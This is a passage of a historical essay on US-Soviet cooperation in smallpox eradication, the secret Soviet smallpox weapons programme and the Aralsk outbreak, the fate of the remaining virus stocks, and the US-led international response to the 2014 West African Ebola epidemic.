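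The arrangement was politically safe enough but less safe medically. Celia Sands, a secretary in Geneva, opened the parcels at an ordinary desk in an open room, and some countries sent specimens in partly sealed envelopes. She and the other staff had a vaccination every year. Nobody in the office caught smallpox, but the official history calls the system "unthinkable now".

The two governments shared specimens but did not trust each other with the virus. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Lev Sandakhchiev recalled that during the collaboration each side strongly suspected the other might turn research on the virus into weapons.

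### Pressure on governments that lagged

Health ministers had voted for eradication in Geneva, but many had little influence over their governments' budgets, and the WHO could only try to persuade those governments. Before each World Health Assembly, Henderson briefed the American and Soviet delegations separately on the campaign's progress. The two delegations kept smallpox on the agenda, which gave him a chance to embarrass delegates from countries that had made too little progress.

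American and Soviet diplomats in countries with smallpox also put pressure on uncooperative health officials. This was a practical advantage of having both superpowers behind the campaign, because a government close to one could not easily dismiss it as the other's project.

The pressure did not always work. Iran hid its smallpox cases from 1970 to 1972, Iraq from 1971 to 1972 and Somalia in 1976, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. The WHO wrongly listed all three as free of the disease until it got better information.

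### From mass vaccination to containment

Zhdanov's 1958 proposal relied on vaccinating whole populations. The WHO's 1966 plan kept mass vaccination but added surveillance and containment, which means finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. This method had experienced supporters on both sides of the Cold War. Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's chief epidemiologist, had developed this kind of surveillance for other diseases, and Henderson had worked with him for years. Karel Raska, the Czechoslovak doctor who headed the WHO's communicable disease division, had promoted it in his own country.

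Under this system every health post sent in a weekly report, even if it had seen no cases. When a report of smallpox arrived, a mobile team went to the village, isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts and most people living nearby. The team also asked who might have infected the patient, then went to that person's village and repeated the work.

This was possible because smallpox spread slowly and visibly. Patients usually infected only a few people close to them, and about two weeks passed between one case and the next. If each patient infects one other person, a chain of infection produces about 26 cases in a year. The official history gives a range of 25 to 50 cases per chain. At that rate, a country with 500 cases a year has only 10 to 20 chains to break.

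Early trials were encouraging. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine and transport for a mass campaign, so it vaccinated only around outbreaks. By June 1967 the outbreaks had largely stopped, although the team had vaccinated only about 750,000 of the region's 12 million people. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which had about 50 million people, A. Ramachandra Rao's team ended transmission within four or five months.

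Other programme directors were slow to follow because mass vaccination was familiar and counting vaccinations was easier than finding cases. In India, supervisors treated a case of smallpox as proof that vaccinators had failed, which gave health posts a reason to hide cases. Surveys of pockmarked faces later suggested that health services had reported perhaps one case in a hundred worldwide, and one in a thousand in Ethiopia. High vaccination coverage was not enough to stop smallpox, which kept spreading in India, Indonesia and Pakistan even though more than three-quarters of people there already had some immunity.

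Henderson later called it a myth that the WHO had conceived of the campaign as mass vaccination, and the 1966 plan supports him. Manela writes that the programme moved quickly to containment once vaccinating everyone proved impractical, but the dates in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* suggest a slower change. West and central African countries adopted containment nationally from late 1968, Indonesia in 1969, Brazil in 1971, India in 1973 and Somalia only in 1977.

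In late 1973 Indian and WHO staff planned to search every house in India within seven to ten days. One state had been reporting about 500 cases a week, and the searchers found 10,000. Containment teams now knew where to go. India had its last case in May 1975, according to *India and the Himalayan Area*, the official history's chapter on the region.

### Coercion in South Asia

Containment made each refusal more serious because one unprotected person near an outbreak could start another chain of infection, whereas a mass campaign could miss some people and still reduce the disease. The historian Paul Greenough (1995), in *Intimidation, coercion and resistance in the final stages*, describes how American doctors working for the WHO in South Asia between 1973 and 1975 responded to this pressure. They intimidated local health officials and sometimes coerced people who refused vaccination. These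 methods helped contain outbreaks but angered health workers and the public, and Greenough suggests that they may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

In Bihar in 1975, health officials came to a tribal family's house with police, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*. Manela describes what may be the same raid, in which the American doctor Lawrence Brilliant and his team broke into a tribal leader's home at night. The man believed that his religion required him to resist, and the team vaccinated him after a violent struggle. *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*, by scholars at a Chinese military medical university, quotes another WHO vaccinator in India, who recalled dragging women and children from under beds and said of locked houses, "we broke down their doors and vaccinated them".

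The official history gives a milder account. It reports that laws against refusing vaccination usually did little good and that forcing patients into hospital led families to hide them, but it also describes some coercion as necessary and effective. Workers in crowded refugee camps withheld food until people accepted vaccination, police stood by during containment work, and Botswana's government threatened to expel a religious group. In a 1972 letter, Henderson, who helped write the history, had dismissed most stories of resistance as excuses by "indolent Health Officers".

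People had reasons to be wary of vaccinators. Manela reports that a study in Dahomey (now Benin) and Togo found that traditional beliefs did not predict refusal well. People in isolated places often associated officials with taxes and conscription. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* reports that the Indian government's coercive family planning campaign, which ran at the same time, made people distrust other health workers. Vaccinators also often came when working people could not be at home.

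Forced vaccination was uncommon in South Asia and worldwide, according to Nepali Times. *Multifaceted contributions*, a study of health workers in India, stresses that field staff worked carefully with communities and hired temporary workers from them. Still, the known cases involved WHO staff and police, so they were more than private misconduct. The Indian government's agreement to the campaign was not consent by the people whom teams vaccinated by force.

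### Working through civil wars

The campaign also had to continue where governments were fighting for control of their own territory. Civil war broke out in Nigeria in 1967, soon after Foege's team had stopped most of the outbreaks in the east. A war over Bangladesh's independence followed in 1971, and fighting spread through the Horn of Africa in the mid-1970s. Manela finds that smallpox staff often negotiated access with armed groups as well as governments.

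In Ethiopia, a Marxist military government overthrew the emperor in 1974. The new government let smallpox work continue, as the old one had, even though the country had changed sides in the Cold War. Henderson told the American broadcaster VOA (2009) that for a long period after the overthrow, smallpox workers were the only people allowed to leave the capital. Floods, kidnappings and armed conflict still interrupted the work repeatedly, and the official history lists serious disruption in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda.

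According to Global Health Chronicles, the last person to catch smallpox naturally, in October 1977, was Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook in Somalia who had volunteered for the smallpox programme. He had been vaccinated, but nobody had checked whether the vaccine had worked.

To certify eradication, the WHO needed information from every country, including some it had barely been in contact with. China, East Germany, North Korea and Vietnam had not been active members when the Assembly approved the campaign in 1966, and South Africa no longer took part. The WHO did not have good enough communications with every country for certification until 1979.

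### Henderson's account and the archives

Officials preparing the final report disagreed over a quotation from the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. During the search for the last cases, a Swedish doctor had circulated a passage from his novel *The First Circle* about the effort needed to cover the "final inch" of any task, and the phrase became popular with field staff. Ladnyi, the report's Soviet co-author, insisted on leaving out both the quotation and any mention of Solzhenitsyn. The novel is about imprisoned scientists who work for Stalin's government in return for better conditions, which made it awkward for a Soviet official to quote.

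In a 1998 article that Manela cites, Henderson called this "the only real failure" in a highly satisfactory collaboration between the superpowers. Ten years later, he told the WHO's *Bulletin* that both countries had "cooperated fully". Manela, who read the programme's archives, concludes that the relationship was "more fraught and fragile" than Henderson's account suggests.

Manela's reading is more convincing. Henderson's account includes the objection to his appointment and the faulty vaccine, either of which could have ended the partnership. He had also told his staff to keep such problems out of sight, so one would expect a smooth public record whether or not relations were smooth. The Chinese scholars also see ideological rivalry in the vetting of officials and the wording of documents, but they follow Manela closely and add little evidence of their own.

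But the disagreement is mostly about how much effort the partnership took. Manela names no quarrel between the superpowers that halted the work, and he agrees that the campaign needed both of them. He attributes its survival partly to the fact that leaders in Moscow and Washington took little interest in it once they had approved it. Neither side could easily use it to pressure poor countries, as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India. That left doctors and mid-level officials free to settle disputes among themselves. They had similar training and the same faith that science could improve poor countries. At the CDC, Sencer diverted staff and money to Bangladesh, arguing that his duty to protect Americans' health required it, and few people in Washington asked questions.

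## Cooperation beside a secret weapons programme

While Soviet health officials were sending smallpox vaccine abroad and Soviet doctors were working with American doctors, Soviet military scientists were developing the virus as a weapon. The United States learned of the weapons programme only in 1989, nine years after the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

### The weapons programme

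In the wars of 1904 to 1921, Russian armies lost more men to disease than to enemy weapons. In about 1928 the Soviet government ordered research into biological weapons. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, describe how the Ministry of Defence took over an institute at Zagorsk, near Moscow, in 1954. Researchers there first looked for better ways to immunise people against smallpox, but during the 1960s the ministry told them to develop weapons from viruses, including smallpox.

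The institute could change direction like this because smallpox research, like some AI research, is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and materials can serve protection or attack. Senior officials also moved between the two kinds of work. General Yefim Smirnov was minister of health from 1947 to 1952 and ran the biological weapons programme for most of the next three decades.

| Decade | Soviet work on eradication | Soviet work on weapons |
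|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Proposes a worldwide campaign in 1958 | Opens the Zagorsk institute; may begin research on smallpox as a weapon |
| 1960s | Becomes the main donor of vaccine | Develops smallpox as a weapon |
| 1970s | Keeps supplying vaccine and tests specimens for the WHO | Tests the weapon; expands the whole programme after signing a treaty against it |
| 1980s | Keeps one of the two authorised stocks of the virus | Continues the research in secret |

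According to Tucker and Zilinskas, American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s contained no firm evidence of a Soviet offensive programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist from the programme, told British intelligence about the smallpox work in 1989. In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty for about 20 years. Ken Alibek defected to the United States that October and gave a fuller account. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid much of the weapons work.

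The evidence that a smallpox weapon existed is strong, because several people who worked in the Soviet system have described it independently. There is much less evidence about why Soviet leaders wanted one. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, and that the government's records remain closed. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

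### The outbreak at Aralsk

In August 1971 smallpox appeared in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill and three died, two of them babies, according to an official Soviet report that stayed secret until Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation. Zilinskas later gave the year as 1972 and the number of deaths as five, but the report is the better source because officials who ran the response wrote it that autumn.

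Doctors took about six weeks to recognise the disease. Health workers then vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds and stopped almost all travel in and out of the city. The outbreak ended. The Soviet government did not report it to the WHO, although international rules required it to.

The physician Alan Zelicoff, who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, thinks the Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow probably did the laboratory tests. The WHO was sending its own specimens there. If Zelicoff is right, one of the campaign's two main laboratories helped confirm an outbreak that the campaign's managers never heard about.

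How smallpox reached Aralsk is disputed. The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher who had just returned from a voyage around the Aral Sea. The official report suggests that she caught it ashore at one of the ship's stops. It also considers trade with Afghanistan, where smallpox was still endemic, as a possible source. But when Zelicoff telephoned her in 2002, she said that only the men had been allowed to leave the ship.

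Zelicoff argues that she caught smallpox from a weapons test. The ship had passed Vozrozhdeniye Island, the Soviet bioweapons test site, around the time she must have been infected. General Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the Soviet Union, had already told a Russian newspaper in 2001 that a smallpox test on the island had infected her. He said that he had reported this to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and that Andropov had ordered him to say no more about it.

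Specialists disagreed about Zelicoff's analysis in commentaries published with Tucker and Zilinskas. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, found the case for a weapons test convincing. So did Serguei Popov, who had worked in Biopreparat for more than 16 years and wrote that the military had tested a smallpox weapon on the island. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover of the University of Louisville pointed out that the dates also fitted two of the port visits. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist in Brazil, noticed that the official report mentions a friend of the patient who fell ill a day before her, although the patient remembered nobody else on board being ill.

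Burgasov is also an unreliable witness. He wrongly said that everyone infected in Aralsk had died. He had also blamed contaminated meat for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, when the bacteria had escaped from a military plant. Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence for a weapons test at Aralsk circumstantial. Only Russian records could settle the question, but a test is still the most likely cause, because the place and timing fit and two people with inside knowledge say the military tested smallpox there.

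Zelicoff also treats the Soviet government's failure to tell the WHO as a sign that it had something sinister to hide. This is weak evidence, because Soviet officials often concealed epidemics out of embarrassment, and Iran, Iraq and Somalia all hid smallpox in the 1970s without any known weapons test to cover up. The silence is better evidence that the partnership with the WHO had limits, since the Soviet Union did not report smallpox on its own territory even though it was the campaign's main vaccine donor.

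Henderson agreed that the outbreak was further evidence of Soviet weapons work, but he rejected Zelicoff's suggestion that the virus might have overcome the vaccine. He pointed out that a single childhood vaccination gives little protection after 20 or 30 years. Waning protection cannot explain every case, because one patient had been vaccinated two and a half years earlier and another had been vaccinated three times. The physician Janet Gilsdorf, another commentator, suspected that the vaccine was weak, because some children in Aralsk with vaccination scars reacted to a new dose as if it were their first.

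### A treaty without inspections

Even if the military did test smallpox near Aralsk in 1971, the test broke no treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but allowed states to develop and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union and 77 other countries signed in April 1972, prohibits states from holding biological agents that they cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as protection against disease. It also bans weapons designed to deliver such agents.

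Under this rule, whether a laboratory may keep a virus depends partly on how it intends to use the virus. Outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the work, and the convention did not provide for inspections. Shortly after agreeing to sign, the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, ordered a large expansion of the weapons programme. By the late 1980s, about 60,000 people worked in it. According to Tucker and Zilinskas, other governments imposed no sanctions when the violation came to light.

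President Richard Nixon, by contrast, had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, before the convention existed. Both superpowers therefore had biological weapons programmes for almost the first three years of the expanded eradication campaign.

### Did eradication make smallpox a better weapon?

When countries stop vaccinating against smallpox, children grow up without protection and older people gradually lose theirs. Cali Slair argues on the history website Not Even Past that the end of vaccination made the virus more dangerous as a potential weapon. If so, the eradication campaign's success created a military opportunity for any state that secretly kept the virus, which raises the suspicion that the Soviet Union supported eradication for this reason.

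The available evidence about Soviet decisions gives little support to that suspicion. The military was developing a smallpox weapon in the 1960s, when vaccination was still widespread and many experts doubted that eradication was possible, so the weapon did not depend on the campaign succeeding.

The motives Zilinskas identifies are also unrelated to eradication. After the Second World War, Soviet leaders learned about Japan's biological weapons and the joint programmes of the United States, Britain and Canada. An internal review then found that the Soviet army had enough bacterial weapons but no viral ones. Around 1970 the leadership decided on a larger programme, partly because Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with good contacts in the Communist Party, helped persuade officials that the new field of genetic engineering had military uses, which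 was also a way to get money for the science.

The programme was also doing poorly in the late 1960s, as the eradication campaign was expanding. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in Biopreparat, said it was so unproductive that military commanders considered closing it. They probably would not have considered this if they had been counting on eradication to make smallpox a better weapon. Eradication would also have made smallpox more dangerous to the Soviet Union, because the disease is contagious and Soviet citizens would have lost their immunity too.

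The argument is more plausible for the later years. Popov wrote that one of the main goals of a new programme in the mid-1970s was to improve the smallpox weapon, and that this research continued until the Soviet Union collapsed. By the mid-1970s eradication was close, and military planners could see that vaccination would soon end, which may have encouraged them to continue. Nobody can say how much this mattered while the records are closed, but a later incentive to keep the weapon would not show that the Soviet Union had proposed eradication to gain a weapon.

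### Cooperation without general trust

The campaign shows that rivals can cooperate on protection without trusting each other in general. Each side had to rely only on specific things the other supplied, and it could check some of the most important ones without either government having to open a military laboratory. The WHO's reference laboratories tested vaccine samples from every producer, so nobody had to take Soviet quality on trust.

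The Soviet Union kept supplying vaccine for the smallpox campaign even though it believed that the United States had a large biological weapons programme. In August 1967, seven months after the expanded campaign began, Soviet leaders issued a secret decree that reviewed evidence of American chemical and biological weapons and called for matching preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by Zilinskas, could not obtain the decree but found a reference to it in an index of closed files.

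There is no equivalent evidence for the American side, because the United States did not know about the Soviet smallpox weapon. Some officials suspected that the Soviets were misusing their research, but it is easier to cooperate despite suspicion than despite proof. If the Americans had learned in 1971 of a smallpox test near Aralsk, Congress or the White House might have ended the partnership.

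Cooperation on vaccine also did not lead to openness about weapons. American officials learned of the Soviet programme from defectors about a decade after the campaign ended, not through the years of shared meetings, specimens and field work.

### The remaining virus

After eradication, laboratories destroyed their smallpox virus or gave it up. Since 1984 the WHO has authorised only two places to keep it, one in each of the Cold War superpowers. The American stock is at the CDC in Atlanta. The other was at the Moscow institute that had tested specimens for the campaign, until Russia moved it to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia. Slair dates the move to 1993 and writes that the WHO had not authorised it beforehand; Jahrling dates it to 1994. VECTOR had been part of the weapons programme, under Biopreparat, and now keeps the virus on the WHO's behalf.

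The WHO first recommended destroying both stocks in 1986. It set a deadline of the end of 1993, then moved it to 1999 and again to 2002. That year the Assembly allowed both countries to keep the virus temporarily for research. In 2011 the Assembly repeated that the stocks should eventually be destroyed but did not fix a date. According to a 2019 report by the WHO's Director-General, the question came up again in 2016, when advances in synthetic biology had made it possible to recreate the virus, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good.

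Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox stocks worry that the virus could escape or be stolen. Henderson was among them, and the People's Health Movement, a campaign group, has repeatedly called for destruction. The American and Russian governments have argued that research on the live virus is still needed to prepare for an outbreak, and that other stocks may exist. In 2014 workers at a US government laboratory found forgotten vials, six of which contained smallpox virus, so a government may not know about every stock even in its own buildings.

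In 2018, most of the WHO's scientific advisers thought that developing new vaccines no longer required live smallpox virus, beyond studies already approved. Most also thought that developing drugs still required it. The first smallpox drug had been approved only that year, and they wanted a second that worked differently. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required live virus.

The committee has since agreed by consensus that both stocks should be kept, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* (variola is the scientific name for smallpox). The World Health Assembly's latest known position is from 2024, when it endorsed keeping them. It planned its next review for 2029 or sooner. The spread of mpox, a related disease, had strengthened the case for keeping the virus. Member states noted that the smallpox research had helped in mpox emergencies, according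 to a WHO progress report for the 2025 Assembly.

Lev Sandakhchiev of VECTOR gave a different reason for hesitating. There had been strong pressure to destroy the stocks to build confidence between the superpowers, but he argued that destroying virus in civilian laboratories would not answer questions about secret military work. VECTOR had an interest in keeping its collection, but the argument is sound, because a state willing to hide a weapons programme could destroy its declared stock in front of witnesses and keep another.

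International experts now inspect both sites for the WHO about every two years, under a 2007 World Health Assembly resolution. They visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. The CDC visit came three months after the US government announced that it had left the WHO, and the inspectors found nothing there that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). The inspections cover the safety and security of the two declared collections but do not extend to Russia's military biological institutes, which Zilinskas described in 2016 as still closed to outsiders.

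## One country taking the lead: the United States and Ebola in 2014

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 spread too fast for governments to work through one dispute after another, as Soviet and American officials had done during the long smallpox campaign. By September cases in West Africa were doubling every three weeks, and much depended on whether a country with money, aircraft and trained staff would use them to help.

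The United States led the international response to the Ebola epidemic. The epidemic caused 28,610 reported cases and 11,323 deaths over 28 months, according to *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), an analysis by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Over 3,500 American personnel took part in the response, and the United States gave $2.4 billion, 41% of the $5.81 billion that donors provided between 2014 and 2016. Congress appropriated $5.4 billion, of which only $3.7 billion was for work abroad, and some of the money was still unspent when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018.

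### From the first cases to the emergency declaration

The first known patient was a two-year-old who died in December 2013 in Meliandou, a Guinean village near the borders with Liberia and Sierra Leone. West Africa had never had a recognised Ebola outbreak, so doctors there first suspected Lassa fever, another viral disease with similar symptoms. Guinea's health ministry heard about a mysterious disease on 10 March 2014. Laboratories in France and Germany then tested blood samples and found Ebola (Coltart, Lindsey and colleagues, 2017, *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*). KFF dates the first laboratory confirmation to 21 March, and the WHO announced the outbreak two days later.

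The United States reacted quickly but on a small scale. The CDC sent five people to Guinea on 31 March, and USAID provided $21 million between March and August. In late April and May the outbreak seemed to be fading. Deborah Malac, the American ambassador to Liberia, later recalled that the few epidemiologists there thought it was over and went home. Her account appears in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Operation United Assistance* (2016), the Pentagon's study of its own response.

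Cases rose again in June. Late that month Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that ran several of the early treatment units, warned that the epidemic was out of control. In mid-July Liberia had two treatment units with 20 beds each. By the end of the month both were full, and people they had turned away were dying in the streets, according to *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016). Another charity, Samaritan's Purse, withdrew after several of its staff caught the disease.

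The WHO declared an international health emergency on 8 August, which by KFF's count was 141 days after the outbreak was first confirmed. Four independent panels later reviewed the response, and all concluded that the WHO's slowness was a significant reason the outbreak got out of control. By August, Ebola had reached crowded cities, where finding every patient's contacts was far harder than in the remote villages of earlier outbreaks. Beth Bell, a senior CDC official, said the disease was already widespread by the time the world understood there was an outbreak, according to Healio's *CDC's Ebola reports detail key programs, lessons from epidemic* (2016).

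### Resolution 2177 and the UN mission

On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asking for a coordinated international response. On 18 September the UN Security Council, in which the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto, unanimously adopted Resolution 2177. The resolution, which the United States had proposed, determined that the epidemic was a threat to international peace and security. The Council had never before said this about a health problem, according to The Global Observatory.

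Resolution 2177, reproduced in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), called on states to lift the general travel and border restrictions that were isolating the three countries, and to send field hospitals, laboratories, aircraft and trained staff. It also urged them to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, counted 130 co-sponsors, a record, and the number later reached 134. China and Russia both voted in favour and described the help they were sending.

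The vote shows that no major power wanted to obstruct the response. It is weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals, because the resolution only "urges" and "calls on" states to help. Each government could support it and then decide for itself what to send and where.

At the same meeting, Ban announced the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), which was to combine the staff and supplies of the UN agencies. His officials thought aid had to grow about twentyfold and estimated that the most urgent needs would cost almost $1 billion. UNMEER aimed for two treatment beds for every suspected or confirmed case. The responders reached that target only in January 2015, when cases were already falling in most areas.

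The United States worked mostly through its own arrangements with the affected governments, not under UNMEER's command, and became an active partner of the UN agencies as their work expanded. In Liberia, the national government ran the common structure, which from late July had one manager in charge of the whole response. Advisers from the WHO, the CDC, USAID and UNMEER eventually met that manager's team every day, and foreign organisations helped chair working groups on burials, laboratories and contact tracing.

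### What the United States sent

President Barack Obama announced the military deployment on 16 September. On 12 September the Pentagon had ordered only a 25-bed hospital for health workers who caught Ebola. On 15 September it broadened the order to include treatment units, laboratories and thousands of troops. Obama named Major General Darryl Williams as the commander. Williams and 13 other officers had reached Liberia less than 24 hours earlier, expecting a few days of fact-finding.

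The United States planned to build 17 treatment units of 100 beds each and authorised up to 4,000 troops, according to Military Times' *U.S. opens new Ebola treatment unit in Liberia* (2014). Almost 3,000 troops went. USAID led the American effort in the field, and the armed forces supported it. In October Obama appointed a coordinator in the White House, and in November he asked Congress for $6.2 billion in emergency money, of which it approved $5.4 billion in December.

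The Pentagon decided that troops would do only what no other organisation could do and would not treat patients. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about the troops' health and about open-ended requests from other agencies. Soldiers therefore built treatment units, flew supplies and trained health workers, while military laboratories tested blood samples. The WHO and MSF used different procedures and protective clothing, so the trainers combined the two into one course that met Liberian rules. Officers of the US Public Health Service, who wear uniforms but do not belong to the armed forces, treated the patients at the 25-bed hospital.

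Others had to staff the remaining units, and in November the WHO was still looking for aid groups to run 14 of them, according to Michigan Public (2014).

The large military mission wound down in February 2015, sooner than the nine to twelve months its commanders had first expected, according to Bangor Daily News' *US military ends Ebola mission in Liberia* (2015). A small headquarters stayed until the end of June.

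### Why Washington acted

Three American aid workers caught Ebola in Liberia and went home for treatment, which brought heavy news coverage. A traveller from Liberia then became ill in Dallas, infected two nurses and died. *Estimating Ebola Treatment Needs, United States* (Rainisch, Asher and colleagues, 2015) reports that hospitals in the United States had treated ten Ebola patients by the end of 2014, six of whom had come from West Africa on medical flights.

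Doctors diagnosed the Dallas case two weeks after Obama announced that he would send troops, so it cannot explain that decision. The case probably had more influence on the appointment of a White House coordinator in October and on the size of the request to Congress.

Officials also feared that Ebola would become permanent in other parts of Africa. Tom Frieden, then director of the CDC, told Huang (2026, *How the Ebola outbreak of 2014 was brought under control*) that he could imagine it spreading across much of the continent for months or years and damaging travel and trade worldwide. A traveller from Liberia had already carried the virus to Nigeria in July, and 20 people fell ill and eight died there before health workers stopped the outbreak. Frieden visited West Africa in late August, and the Pentagon's study treats his account of what he saw there as the likely turning point in Washington.

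Forecasts made the danger look even greater. A CDC model using data up to 28 August estimated that Liberia alone would have about 23,000 reported cases by the end of October if nothing changed. The actual number of reported cases by then was 6,525.

The last reason, a practical one, was that the American armed forces could bring in ships, cargo planes and helicopters at short notice. Liberia's roads were close to impassable in the rainy season, and one aviation commander said his aircraft took two hours to deliver material that would otherwise have taken weeks. By September, MSF and the Liberian government had both asked for American military help. Few other governments had comparable transport, and none was offering it on that scale.

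### A country each

Britain concentrated on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea. At the Security Council, the British ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, described a plan to fund hundreds of beds in Sierra Leone and the staff for them. The French ambassador, François Delattre, said that France would focus on Guinea in response to a request. The division followed old ties. Sierra Leone had been a British colony, Guinea had been a French one, and freed American slaves had helped to found Liberia.

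| Country | Reported cases | Deaths | Main outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 3,811 | 2,543 | France |
| Liberia | 10,678 | 4,810 | United States |
| Sierra Leone | 14,124 | 3,956 | Britain |

The case and death figures come from Coltart and colleagues. Dividing the work by country gave each donor one host government to deal with and reduced the risk of duplication. Some disputes still arose, and doctors and nurses in Sierra Leone stopped work to demand an assurance that a new British-built centre for infected health workers would admit local staff as well as foreigners.

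This division of labour was real cooperation, because each government left most of the work in two countries to the others. But the three governments were allies, so their cooperation does not show that rivals would have agreed on a similar plan. China, Cuba and Russia sent their own teams to the same region.

### How to stop Ebola without a vaccine

Without a vaccine or a proven drug, health workers relied on methods that dated from the first known outbreak in 1976. They traced everyone who had been in contact with a patient and checked them for fever for 21 days, the longest Ebola normally takes to cause symptoms. They isolated anyone who fell ill. They also buried the dead without letting relatives wash or touch the bodies, which remain infectious. In August 2014 about 60% of new infections in Guinea were linked to funerals, and in November the share in Sierra Leone was about 80%.

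An epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*, studied Lofa County, the first part of Liberia that Ebola reached. They estimated that a patient who stayed in the community infected about 1.5 others on average, and that isolation followed, if necessary, by a safe burial cut this by 62%. If *h* is the share of patients who seek care, the average number of people each patient infects is

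*R* = 1.5 × (1 − 0.62*h*)

The best estimate of *h* for early June 2014 is 36%, which gives an *R* of about 1.2 and a growing epidemic. By late October *h* had risen to about 87%, which gives an *R* of about 0.7 and a shrinking one. *R* falls to 1 when *h* reaches about 54%. These figures are only illustrative, because transmission varied widely from week to week and the estimates of *h* are very uncertain, but they show why responders needed both enough beds and people willing to use them.

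### Treatment units that opened too late

The first American-built unit opened in Tubmanburg on 10 November. Treatment beds in Liberia had begun to outnumber new cases in late September, and new cases had peaked by early October. American troops had contributed little to the units that were open by then. The largest was a tented unit that MSF had opened in Monrovia, the capital, with 120 beds in August.

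American forces eventually built 11 treatment units, which treated a total of 28 Ebola patients. Nine of the 11 treated none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*, which cites a New York Times investigation. Across Liberia, the government and its partners built 25 of a planned 27 units, and three of the 25 never opened.

Some of the units that opened late were still useful. The Pulitzer Center describes a Liberian unit that opened at the end of December, after problems with its plumbing and laboratory, and immediately received dozens of suspected patients. Most had other diseases, but someone had to examine them safely to find that out. By mid-January the unit had only six confirmed Ebola patients in four large wards.

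Moses Massaquoi, a Liberian official who helped run the response, thought the units had come too late. If they had been ready when Liberia needed them, he said, "they wouldn't have been too much", Fox News reported. The decision to build them was reasonable in mid-September, when patients were dying outside full wards and nobody knew that the peak was a few weeks away. Finishing so many after the wards had emptied is harder to defend, although the army did cut the planned units from 100 beds to 50 and never built several of them.

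### What the added beds achieved

The 11 American-built units were a small part of the total. Researchers have estimated the effect of all the beds by modeling how the epidemic would have gone without part of the response.

Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, applied the CDC's forecasting model to Liberia. They sorted patients into three groups and adjusted the group sizes until the model matched the reported cases. The best match had 20% of patients in treatment units, 35% in simpler care centres or in homes with safer care and burial, and 45% at home without effective isolation. In the model, they then moved patients from the safer settings into the last group and counted the extra cases.

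In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues modelled 12 districts separately. Their model let transmission in the community fall for reasons other than beds, such as safer burials. To isolate the effect of the added beds, they then removed them from the model but kept the other changes. Funk and colleagues did something similar for Lofa County, where MSF replaced a 10-bed unit with a 100-bed one in August.

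| Study | Place and period | Change in the model | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Meltzer | Liberia, 23 September–31 October 2014 | No treatment units | 2,244 more cases |
| Washington and Meltzer | Same | No community care | 4,487 more cases |
| Washington and Meltzer | Same | Neither | 9,097 more cases |
| Kucharski and colleagues | Sierra Leone, June 2014–February 2015 | No added beds | 56,600 more cases |
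| Kucharski and colleagues | Same | Same beds four weeks earlier | 12,500 fewer cases |
| Funk and colleagues | Lofa County, June–October 2014 | Capacity stays at 10 beds | 4.7 times as many cases |
| Funk and colleagues | Same | Capacity stays at 40 patients | 1.4 times as many cases |
| Funk and colleagues | Same | No rise in the share seeking care | 1.9 times as many cases |

The Sierra Leone study is the strongest evidence that added beds saved lives on a large scale. At a death rate of about 70%, 56,600 cases would have meant about 40,000 deaths. But the estimate of 56,600 depends heavily on how many cases went unreported. It falls to 29,200 if 40% of cases were reported and rises to 148,000 if 80% were. The model also overstates the beds' effect by assuming that patients in them infected nobody, though it understates it by ignoring that the beds made contact tracing and safe burials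 easier. The Sierra Leonean and British governments and various charities supported these beds, so the study provides little evidence about the American units in Liberia.

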